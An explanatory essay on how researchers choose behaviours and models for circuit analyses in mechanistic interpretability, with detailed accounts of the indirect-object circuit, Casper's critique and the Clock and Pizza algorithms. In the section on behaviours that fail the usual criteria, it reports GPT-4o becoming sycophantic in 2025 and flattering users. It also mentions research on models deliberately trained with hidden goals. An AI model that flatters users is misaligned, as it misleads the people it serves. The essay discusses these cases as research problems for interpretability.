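# Selection effects and unreported failures in published circuit analyses

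## What a circuit analysis is and where selection can enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs, by taking it apart and describing what the pieces do. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. A neural network, however, never had source code. Developers design a training process, and that process sets the network's internal numbers.

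In a circuit analysis, researchers claim that a small part of a network carries out one particular behaviour, and they explain how. They have published analyses of behaviours such as choosing the right name to end a sentence, picking a year later than a given year, and forming acronyms. How much we can learn from these cases about language models in general depends on why researchers attempted, finished and published each one.

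### What a language model computes

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For example, given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually predicts "Mary", as most readers would. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it is tiny by today's standards.

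GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token enters it as a list of numbers, a vector, which then passes through a stack of 12 layers. Every layer computes two things, an attention output a and an MLP output f, and adds both to the vector h that it received:

h(new) = h(old) + a + f

Because each layer only adds to a running sum, a late component can read what an early one wrote. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

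Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and the head brings in information from each of those tokens in proportion to its weight. If a head working at the final "to" puts most of its weight on "Mary", researchers say it attends to "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all, and "head 9.9" means layer 9, head 9, counting from zero. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies each position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (called a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix.

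After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next token was "Mary" and the model gave it a probability of 49%, the loss on that token would be about 0.71. At 100%, the loss would be zero.

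### The indirect-object circuit

In the example sentence, Mary is the indirect object, who receives the drink, and John is the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences correctly in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose this task partly because a simple algorithm solves it, and they built their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects.

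Their main measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with that difference, the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one, because a logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The right name beat the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, though its average probability was only 49%, with the rest spread over all other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run of the task. So "GPT-2 small completes the sentence with Mary" means that the model has a strong tendency to do so, not that it always does.

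To find the parts responsible for a behaviour, researchers treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads or MLP layers, and its edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph that they claim carries out the behaviour. They test this claim by interfering with the network while it runs.

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, to see what the model loses. The crudest value is zero, but later components may depend on a head's usual output level, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used the average output over prompts with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". The choice of prompts matters because an average over the original sentences would still indicate that some name occurs twice,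 which is part of what the model needs to find the answer.

Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, stores every component's output, and then repeats one run with a single component's output taken from the other. If putting a head's output from the altered prompt into the original run ruins the preference for "Mary", the head is necessary. If putting its original output into the altered run brings the preference back, the head is sufficient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses these terms for the two tests. Wang and colleagues refined the method into path patching, which passes the swapped output along chosen connections only, and traced the circuit backwards from the logits.

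They ended with 26 attention heads, which they grouped into 7 classes. Together the heads implement a three-step algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "and", record that the token before it was "John" |
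| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the "and" after the first, which also marks "John" as a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
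| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Do the opposite of name movers: lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if a researcher ablates the name movers |

The counts add up to 26 only if they include three heads that Wang and colleagues labelled "fuzzy". These are one duplicate token head and two induction heads, and their attention is less focused than those names suggest. The circuit also leaves the MLP layers unexplained, and they ran without ablation in these experiments.

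Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. If F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit alone, the gap between the two is the measure, and a small gap is good. Here the gap was 0.46 against a full score of 3.56. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the model's performance, a figure that later re-tests by other methods have revisited. (Those ablations covered attention heads only.)

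A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. They therefore added two criteria. Completeness requires that the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both, and minimality requires that every head in the circuit make a difference under at least one ablation.

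### What automated discovery returns

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure for finding a circuit into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts that elicit it and a measure of success; they decide what counts as a component; and they use patching to remove whatever the behaviour does not depend on. Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so the paper automates the last step with an algorithm called ACDC. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces the signal at each connection with the signal from an altered prompt. If the replacement shifts the model's output probabilities by less than a preset threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. A lower threshold leaves a larger subgraph.

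For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Later methods are faster. Edge attribution patching, for example, estimates the importance of all the connections at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas ACDC needs a separate run for each candidate connection.

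The result in each case is a subgraph, with a score for how much its parts matter. It might show that head 9.9 strongly affects the output, but someone still has to think of and test the further claim that the head copies names. Wang and colleagues noticed that the name movers attended mostly to the right name and guessed that they copied whatever they attended to. To test this, they fed each head the internal representation of a name and looked at which tokens its output favoured. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

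Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this stage "less formulaic" than the ones before it. Researchers rely on intuition, build custom experiments for each guess, and repeat the process until they are satisfied. Their papers rarely show these rounds, only the description they settled on. More recent search methods still leave this stage to researchers. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to do the pruning, automates "the search alone". *S^3martCirc* (2026) goes somewhat further and computes a numerical measure of each component's role during the search.

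*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) also had an AI agent do the explaining. It took six published circuit analyses and gave the agent the components of each circuit and 20 prompts. The agent formed hypotheses, ran its own experiments and described what each component did, and a second model compared those descriptions with the human ones. The agent was competitive but did not consistently match the published analyses. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human analyses. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, another small model, a "previous token head", yet on 150 samples of ordinary text it gave the previous token its highest attention in only 42% of cases. Because the agent is scored against published explanations, this method cannot show how it would perform on a circuit that no person has managed to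 explain.

That last situation is the important one for the published record. A researcher can have a subgraph that passes the faithfulness test and still not know what half of its heads do. Rai and colleagues' guide for beginners advises a researcher whose hypothesis fails to analyse further and form a new one. This is sensible advice, but the procedure ends only when a hypothesis succeeds. In practice, people run out of time or interest and stop without an explanation.

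A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as French text and computer code, which makes it hard to sum up in one description. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the network's activity that each respond to one recognisable concept. The usual tool is a sparse dictionary, most often a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a component's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero at any moment, from which it can approximately rebuild the original activity. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and using too many entries at once. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, and someone still has to work out what it stands for. A circuit can then have features as its nodes instead of heads and MLP layers.

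### Where selection can enter

Suppose a neighbour posts photographs of ten good loaves of bread over a winter. We can't tell from them how well he bakes, because he photographs the loaves that rise and throws the flat ones away. This is a selection effect. Researchers call the equivalent pile of unpublished studies the file drawer. We would also need the denominator, which is the total number of loaves he baked. The same ten photographs could come from twelve loaves, a success rate of 83%, or from sixty, a rate of 17%. Even if we knew the total, we could infer little about how well he would make croissants if he only ever baked the easiest recipe in the book. Checking the discarded loaves wouldn't help, because he never tried croissants.

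Circuit analysis has both problems, in principle, and they can arise at five points in the work.

1. The behaviour. A language model does a vast number of things, and a researcher picks one. If the pick favours behaviours that look easy to explain, the published circuits will be tidier than the average behaviour.

2. The model. The same behaviour may run through a few heads in one network and be smeared across hundreds in another. Small models are also cheaper to take apart.

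3. Prompts and measures. Someone has to choose the sentence templates, the wrong answer to compare against, the kind of ablation, and whether to average over all prompts or look at them one by one. Several options are usually defensible. They need not give the same result, and a researcher who tries a few can keep the one that gives the cleanest circuit.

4. Comparison with chance. A search over 32,000 connections will tend to return some subgraph that scores well. A null test, which runs the same analysis where no real mechanism should be found, shows how good a score one gets for nothing; without it, a lucky subgraph and a real mechanism can look alike.

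5. The write-up. A researcher left with a tangle of heads may shelve the project, or may publish the heads that made sense and give the others a sentence in an appendix.

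## How the behaviours to be explained are chosen

Wang and colleagues were unusually open about why they studied indirect object identification. They picked a task they expected to be able to explain, and they acknowledged that choosing tasks this way favours behaviours that are easy to interpret. They called their work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. They thought the task was probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general, and of the behaviours people might most want to understand.

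Wang and colleagues chose their task mainly because it is crisp and algorithmic. They expected an algorithm's separate steps to correspond to separate components that a researcher could find. They also thought it more likely that a single circuit would handle most of such a task, rather than a mixture of mechanisms that each handle some of the prompts. Predicting "cream" after "ice" is about as simple as a prediction gets, but it has no intermediate steps to discover. They suspected that most of what language models do is closer to this example, and relies on many correlations and rules of thumb, each spread thinly over many components.

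They suspected this but had not measured it. But Sharkey and colleagues gave a similar account of the whole field in 2025, writing that researchers had chosen tasks partly for their simplicity and that attempts to explain more arbitrary circuits had been less successful.

### A list of wanted behaviours

Several of the indirect-object paper's authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Before the paper came out, Redwood published *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*, which asked the public for more behaviours to study and described what the team looked for in a task. By then the team had already analysed the indirect-object task and was considering many more studies of the same kind.

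Redwood's ideal task had three properties. It occurred in ordinary training text, preferably in a form that a simple search pattern could find. A simple heuristic solved it, preferably one that fit in a Python function. GPT-2 small already followed that heuristic, at least roughly. Redwood did not require the model to be right every time, or even to rank the right answer first.

By these standards, identifying the indirect object was only a fairly good task, because it is hard to search a large body of text for sentences that contain one. Redwood rated acronym generation and induction higher. In acronym generation, GPT-2 small continues "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (" with "BGA". Induction is the tendency to continue a repeated sequence the way it went the first time, which helps a model spell a name like Tchaikovsky on its second appearance. The list also included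 guessing somebody's email address from their name and employer, making a verb agree with a distant subject, and counting upwards in numbered citations. Readers can't tell from the list which of these tasks Redwood later tried and gave up on.

Redwood was less excited about closing brackets and about close variations of known examples, although it listed a few. This makes sense for a team looking for new material, but close variations are also how one would test whether an explanation holds beyond the sentences it came from.

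Readers suggested more behaviours. Some had obvious problems. Given a distance in miles, for example, GPT-2 small mostly produced a figure in kilometres in the right format but with the wrong number. Others worked well, such as completing "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Gould, Ho and colleagues analysed that behaviour in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, though they may have arrived at it independently. They found that just two attention heads could perform most of the task, and that their findings carried over to months and numbers. A search with criteria like Redwood's will tend to find behaviours with small, tidy circuits, because the criteria are meant to select them.

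### What makes a behaviour tractable

Published tasks have a lot in common, and most of it follows from how the methods work.

The logit difference compares one right token with one wrong one, so the behaviour needs an answer that fits in a single token. A paragraph-long answer has many acceptable versions, and each token in it depends on the ones the model has already written. Researchers also want many prompts with the same layout, which ordinary text does not provide. In the indirect-object templates, the second "John" always plays the same role, so researchers can average what a head does there over thousands of sentences.

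Activation patching also requires an altered prompt that differs from the original in only one respect. Swapping a name does this easily, but it is much harder to make a rude email polite without changing anything else.

The model must also do the task reasonably well, since otherwise there is little to explain. The analysis is much easier if a person can guess the algorithm beforehand. For example, someone who already suspects that a head must detect the repeated name knows what to look for among 144 heads.

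*The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an evaluation of interpretability research, includes published analyses to replicate. Its circuit tasks include identifying the indirect object, acronyms, "greater-than" (picking a later year), function descriptions in Python code, pronouns and balanced brackets. The table below covers four of these tasks and adds induction and modular addition, or clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2).

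| Behaviour | Example | Answer to score | A possible contrast prompt | Rule a person could write down first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | The second "Tchaikovsky" in a text | The next fragment of the name | The same text with a different name earlier on | Find the last time this token appeared and repeat what followed |
| Indirect object | "John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | A sentence with three different names | Output the name that occurs once |
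| Greater-than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | Any ending above 17 | A start year ending in 01 | Pick a larger number |
| Docstring completion | The description of a Python function | The name of the next argument | The same function with other argument names | Copy the arguments in order |
| Gendered pronouns | "Lisa is great. I really like" | "her" | "John" in place of "Lisa" | Match the pronoun to the name |
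| Modular addition | 9 and 5, on a twelve-hour clock | 2 | Two other numbers | Add, divide and keep the remainder |

All six fit the criteria well, with a few qualifications. Greater-than has up to 82 right answers in this example (18 to 99), so a single pair of tokens cannot capture it. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) also called the model's mathematical abilities "limited". Variengien had also co-written the indirect-object paper, so the same small circle of people chose more than one of these tasks. Acronyms, which are not in the table, stretch the single-token rule because the model writes them over several tokens.

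Modular addition differs from the rest in that researchers trained a small network to do only that. It is also an exception to the last column, because most people know how to add and take a remainder, but few would have guessed that the network does it with sines and cosines.

No one seems to have published a count of the distinct behaviours that circuit papers have explained. The existing collections are small. *MechRL* trained its search agent on twelve behaviours, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers four tasks. Part of the reason is that anyone who invents a search method needs known circuits to test it on, and so returns to indirect object identification. Also, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), conferences and journals can accept a paper purely because its method is new, with no demonstrated application. A researcher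 with a new method then has little reason to look for a new behaviour as well. The number of circuit papers is therefore a poor guide to the number of behaviours explained.

### Behaviours that fail the criteria

The table would exclude most uses of language models. Orgad and colleagues point out that many mechanistic studies examine the prediction of a single token, whereas in real use models generate many tokens in a row. They still consider the simplified settings valuable as controlled testbeds, but warn that the insights may not transfer.

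Sycophancy is an ordinary behaviour that matters but does not suit the usual form of circuit analysis. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. No single token makes a reply sycophantic. There is also no obvious template, or a contrast prompt that changes only what invites flattery, and it would be difficult to write a Python function that recognises undue praise.

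Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, discusses the sycophancy case as a supporter of the field who wants it to do better. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Potts writes that, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit. Circuit methods therefore played no visible part in solving an urgent problem that was outside the set of tasks researchers had picked for themselves. A circuit analysis of sycophancy might still have worked, since perhaps nobody tried one.

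Even a task that meets all the criteria is a human-defined category, which may not match how the network processes the examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) calls the usual workflow "hypothesis-driven", because researchers first define a task and then look for the circuit behind it. The paper applies existing search methods to datasets that mix two tasks which the model handles through distinct mechanisms, and finds that the methods can merge both mechanisms into one circuit. It instead proposes sorting the examples by how the model processes them and then looking for a separate circuit in each group. This relaxes the assumption that each task has one mechanism, although researchers still have to choose the dataset.

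Picking behaviours at random may not solve the whole problem. *Representation biases* (2025) compares models that had learned several tasks with models that had learned only the easy one, and finds that their internal activity looked very similar. The easy features gave strong signals, while the others were hard to see even though the model needed them. The paper warns of a "streetlight effect" in which the whole field studies whatever its tools detect most reliably. If that is right, a researcher who chose a behaviour at random would still tend to find and describe its easy parts. Those parts would be real and would affect the output, but they might not be the whole explanation.

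### Casper's critique

In early 2023, Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, argued in detail against the field's choice of problems. He criticised some of its best-known papers, including the one on indirect-object identification.

Casper began with the selection of examples. A network has many neurons and connections, and even more possible subnetworks. If researchers look through many of these, present the few that make sense and do not correct for the search, some of those few may make sense by luck. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple hypotheses. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Casper's examples came from image models. The pictures on one paper's cover, which showed what individual neurons respond to, were much easier to make sense of than typical pictures in a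 public collection of such images.

He then complained that none of these papers gave details of how the task had been selected or argued that it was particularly relevant to making AI safe. Some of the results could therefore have been "p-hacked". P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until one gives a publishable result, and reporting only that one.

Wang and colleagues gave reasons for choosing their task, but they did not say how many others they had looked into, so readers cannot tell how selective the choice was. The comparison with p-hacking also needs some care. A p-hacked medical result is often false because the drug does not work, whereas a team that tries ten behaviours and publishes the one that gave a clean circuit may have found a real circuit. The mistake is to generalise from that circuit to the other nine behaviours. A researcher who searches through many subnetworks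 for a single behaviour does risk a false finding. Casper's critique covers both problems, which call for different remedies.

Casper's last objection was that the tasks have trivial solutions. When a person can easily write down how to solve a problem, it is also easy to hypothesize what the network is doing, but we train neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down. In a later interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Casper divided the work into generating a hypothesis and confirming it. He thought the field was making progress on confirmation, but generating hypotheses seemed to him about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from a description or from examples. He said that researchers had made a lot of their progress by choosing very simple problems where hypotheses come easily.

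Filan was not convinced that generation is that hard. A researcher has the task description, examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and all of its internal numbers. Programmers also already have tools that establish useful facts about code without explaining all of it. Casper agreed that having all three kinds of information helps in practice, but he knew of no proof that it removes the difficulty.

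### The Charlie sentence

Casper illustrated his point with an example he wrote himself, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates. The text ends with "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to", and the right answer is obviously Charlie.

The three steps that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are to identify the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the name that is left. The names in the sentence are Alice, Bob, Charlie, Charlie and Bob, so the algorithm removes Bob and Charlie and outputs "Alice". But when Casper ran the sentence through GPT-2 small, the model output the correct answer, "Charlie".

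So the model can identify at least some indirect objects in a way that the published algorithm does not describe. Casper concluded that the circuit explains only how the model finds the indirect object in a restricted set of sentences, which is a narrower task than the circuit's name suggests. This seems right, and one of the paper's peer reviewers also objected to how it defined the task. But the example is a single sentence, so we can't tell from it how often the model relies on something other than the published algorithm.

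Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, so that both names occurred twice and the three-step algorithm had no name left to output. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. They had predicted this weakness from the circuit, and one of them found such examples in only an hour, which is good evidence that the circuit matters. They admitted that they could also have found the examples without it, with more trial and error. But the model still preferred the right name about 77% of the time on prompts where the algorithm gives no answer. Either something else was helping, or the real mechanism is less clear-cut than the algorithm.

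Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain the behaviour on their own set of prompts. Other people overstate this claim when they shorten it to "researchers have found how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects".

Casper wrote that all of these papers make fairly compelling cases for their mechanisms. He praised the ablation tests in the indirect-object paper, and thought that the work on modular addition and on curve detection in image models left little room for doubt. He also wanted exploratory work on toy problems to continue, as long as it stopped taking up most of the field's effort. His complaint was about what we can learn from a collection of such papers.

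### The case for starting with simple behaviours

One reader answered Casper that science is full of toy problems whose solutions led to theories that work on real ones. Genetics is a good example. Gregor Mendel studied pea traits that came in two clear forms, such as round or wrinkled seeds, and avoided traits that shaded into each other. This is the kind of selection for easy cases that this section describes, yet the units of inheritance he inferred were later found in many other organisms.

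Mendel's case also shows the limits of the argument, because a convenient case can reveal a general mechanism and still be a poor guide to how common simple cases are. Most traits that people care about do not follow his simple ratios. Height, for example, depends on thousands of genes. Someone who had used his peas to estimate what share of traits follow a simple ratio would have greatly overestimated it.

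Casper accepted the general point about toy problems but questioned whether these ones were close enough to real problems, given that people can solve them by hand. He had also seen no clear trend towards competitive tools after about six years of work on circuits. There is at least one good counterexample, induction, which is as simple as any behaviour in the table. Both Potts and Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of the heads behind it with improving state-space models, a rival family of language models. Earlier state-space models lacked an equivalent mechanism, and the discovery influenced the design of later ones. This shows that studying an easy case can have practical benefits, but it is a single success and doesn't indicate how many other behaviours have a mechanism that clean.

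Filan offered a different defence, that researchers may start with toy problems to learn what kinds of structure make a network understandable and then build networks with more of it. Leo Gao describes a similar programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His team at OpenAI trained models with sparse connections, in which half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as indirect object identification. The original circuit for that task has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao hopes that researchers will find recurring patterns in small models they fully understand, and learn from an interpretable GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

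Gao acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from these models are generally much less interpretable than the ones in the circuits his team isolated. So even in a network built to be understood, the published circuits are easier to interpret than the average part. His argument gives a good reason to begin with simple cases, but only work on harder cases can show whether the lessons carry over.

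More recent debate is about what should guide the choice instead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues suggest starting from a goal that matters for AI safety and then picking a concrete task that measures progress towards it, such as working out the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one. Potts likewise urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, and not only toy problems that show off a method.

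David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responded to Nanda with the story of Venetian glassmaking. As Orgad and colleagues summarise it, he argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful, so curiosity is a reasonable guide. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world. Orgad and colleagues do not really disagree. They want the field to track practical use without demanding it from every paper.

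Bau makes a good argument for letting researchers study what they like. It doesn't make their choices any more representative, and Bau did not claim that it did. Choosing by importance would not produce a random sample either. But a team committed to explaining sycophancy can't quietly switch to acronyms when the work goes badly, so we could learn something from its failures.

Casper's own remedy was to have someone other than the explainers choose the behaviour. In February 2023 he published two small trained networks and challenged others to work out the rule he had used to label their training data. His *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that other researchers solved both within months, the second "with some reservations". The first network classified images of handwritten digits, and *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* gives a solution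 that Casper confirmed. The second was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Its solvers explained how the network worked but did not find Casper's rule, and their write-up argues that the network never learned it.

Solving both problems is a respectable result, even with the reservations, and it counts against the idea that these methods work only on problems their users have picked. But both networks were tiny, and Casper had built each one around a rule that he could write down.

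## Which models are studied, and whether the findings carry over to larger ones

Casper's two networks were tiny, and so are most of the models behind the published circuits. In their survey, Rai and colleagues list seven circuits and the model each came from. They say the list is incomplete, but it is a fair sample of the well-known results. A "toy" model here is a very small transformer that researchers train for study.

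| Behaviour | Model | Nodes in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Two-layer toy model, GPT-2 small | 2 attention heads |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 26 attention heads |
| Docstring completion | Four-layer toy model | Not listed |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 attention heads, 4 MLP layers |
| Gender bias in pronouns | GPT-2 small | 21 attention heads and MLP layers |
| Subject-verb agreement | Pythia-70M | Fewer than 100 features |
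| Arithmetic | Llama 3 8B | 6 to 20 attention heads, depending on the operation, and every MLP layer |

Six of the seven circuits come from models no larger than GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and four involve GPT-2 small itself. The seventh comes from Llama 3 8B, which is about 65 times as large.

Researchers have since moved to somewhat larger models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, covers twelve open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and extends it to Llama 3.1 8B. But researchers still use GPT-2 small, which *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares with five models of the same design trained from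 different random starting points. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes current research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks.

Companies' private models rarely appear in published circuit analyses. Two examples are Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, each studied by the company's own researchers.

### Why small models dominate

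The obvious reason to study small models is that they take less computing. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads to test, while Chinchilla has 5,120, and each run of Chinchilla also takes far more computing. Faster search methods only partly solve this. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used a method whose number of runs does not grow with the model, but still left the two largest Pythia models out of its circuit search because of the computing required. Larger models also need more memory. The character-counting study ran on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up 18 gigabytes, whereas a 70-billion-parameter model would need 140 before processing any text.

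Researchers also need a model's weights to patch its components. Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma or Llama, but the companies behind the leading commercial models generally keep theirs private. Pythia is also attractive because its developers released 154 training snapshots of each model. Software is less of an obstacle than it used to be. TransformerLens, a free library for reading and altering a model's internal activity, now handles open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and both the character-counting study and the Llama 3.1 replication used it.

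Earlier results also influence what gets studied. Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that were simple enough for small models and that others had already analysed, because the earlier analyses gave them clues about what to look for. This is sensible, but it means the choices of model and behaviour reinforce each other, because small models perform only simple behaviours well.

Whether the choice of models matters depends on universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that if the hypothesis holds, lessons from small models will transfer to the ones people use. If it fails, they argue, the field should focus on automated methods that work directly on the models of interest.

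### Clock and pizza

Researchers have revised their explanations of toy models more than once, even though these models should be easy to explain. The networks are small, the tasks have exact answers, and a researcher can check every possible input.

Modular addition is the best-known example. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a one-layer transformer does it. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face. To add 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock, it adds the angle for 9 (270°) to the angle for 5 (150°). The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. In symbols, the network's score for a candidate answer c is

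cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The cosine is largest when c equals a + b, up to full turns of the circle. Real networks use several circles at once, each with its own value of w.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. One, a standard transformer, used this "Clock" algorithm. The other had constant attention, so it could not use attention to multiply its inputs, as the Clock requires. It also placed the numbers on circles, but then used a different algorithm, which they named the "Pizza".

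The Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding the angles. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies inside the circle, halfway from the centre towards 7 o'clock. Every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint somewhere on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock, so the network can read off the answer by finding which line the midpoint is on. Its score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, and the method fails when they are exactly opposite. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, though their sums differ. Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

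Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas' differing predictions. As the Pizza formula predicts, the Pizza network's score for the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs. The formula also predicts that the network's output will respond in the same way to small changes in either input. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the Pizza network scored 99% and the Clock network 33%. When the researchers isolated each circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits. The Clock formula, though wrong for this network, still accounted for about 75%, which someone who had tried only that formula could have taken for a decent fit with some noise.

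These findings don't refute Nanda's account of his own network, but they show that it doesn't describe how all networks do modular addition. Small changes in a network's width or attention were enough to switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, or used procedures that involved no circles.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more general algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, a few remainders can be enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the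 answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers and on many different moduli, and they note that earlier work had concentrated on prime moduli and on "representative networks from few seeds". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds a common structure, and describes the Pizza's arrangement of points as a flattened version of a more general shape.

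Both descriptions may be right at different levels of detail. The general algorithm covers more networks, but predicting which sums a particular network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

### Two explanations of networks that multiply permutations

The next dispute was sharper because two teams used the same set-up. The network receives two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and must name the permutation that results from applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and applying two in succession is always equivalent to a single one. Mathematicians call this operation multiplication in the permutation group S5.

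Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Reorderings can be turned into matrices in several standard ways, called representations, and their main network seemed to use two of them. They checked its outputs, weights and neurons. The two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When the researchers kept only the part of the output that their algorithm predicted, loss on new examples fell by 70%, so the discarded part looked like noise.

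That is a strong result by the standards of the field, but Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up and concluded instead that the network never multiplies matrices. They found that almost every neuron receives only a few distinct values before the non-linear step. Those values sort the reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put object 5 in first place. A neuron adds a number for the left input to a number for the right input, and the two cancel if and only if the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset. The 25 facts of the form "object i is in place j" together identify any reordering of five objects.

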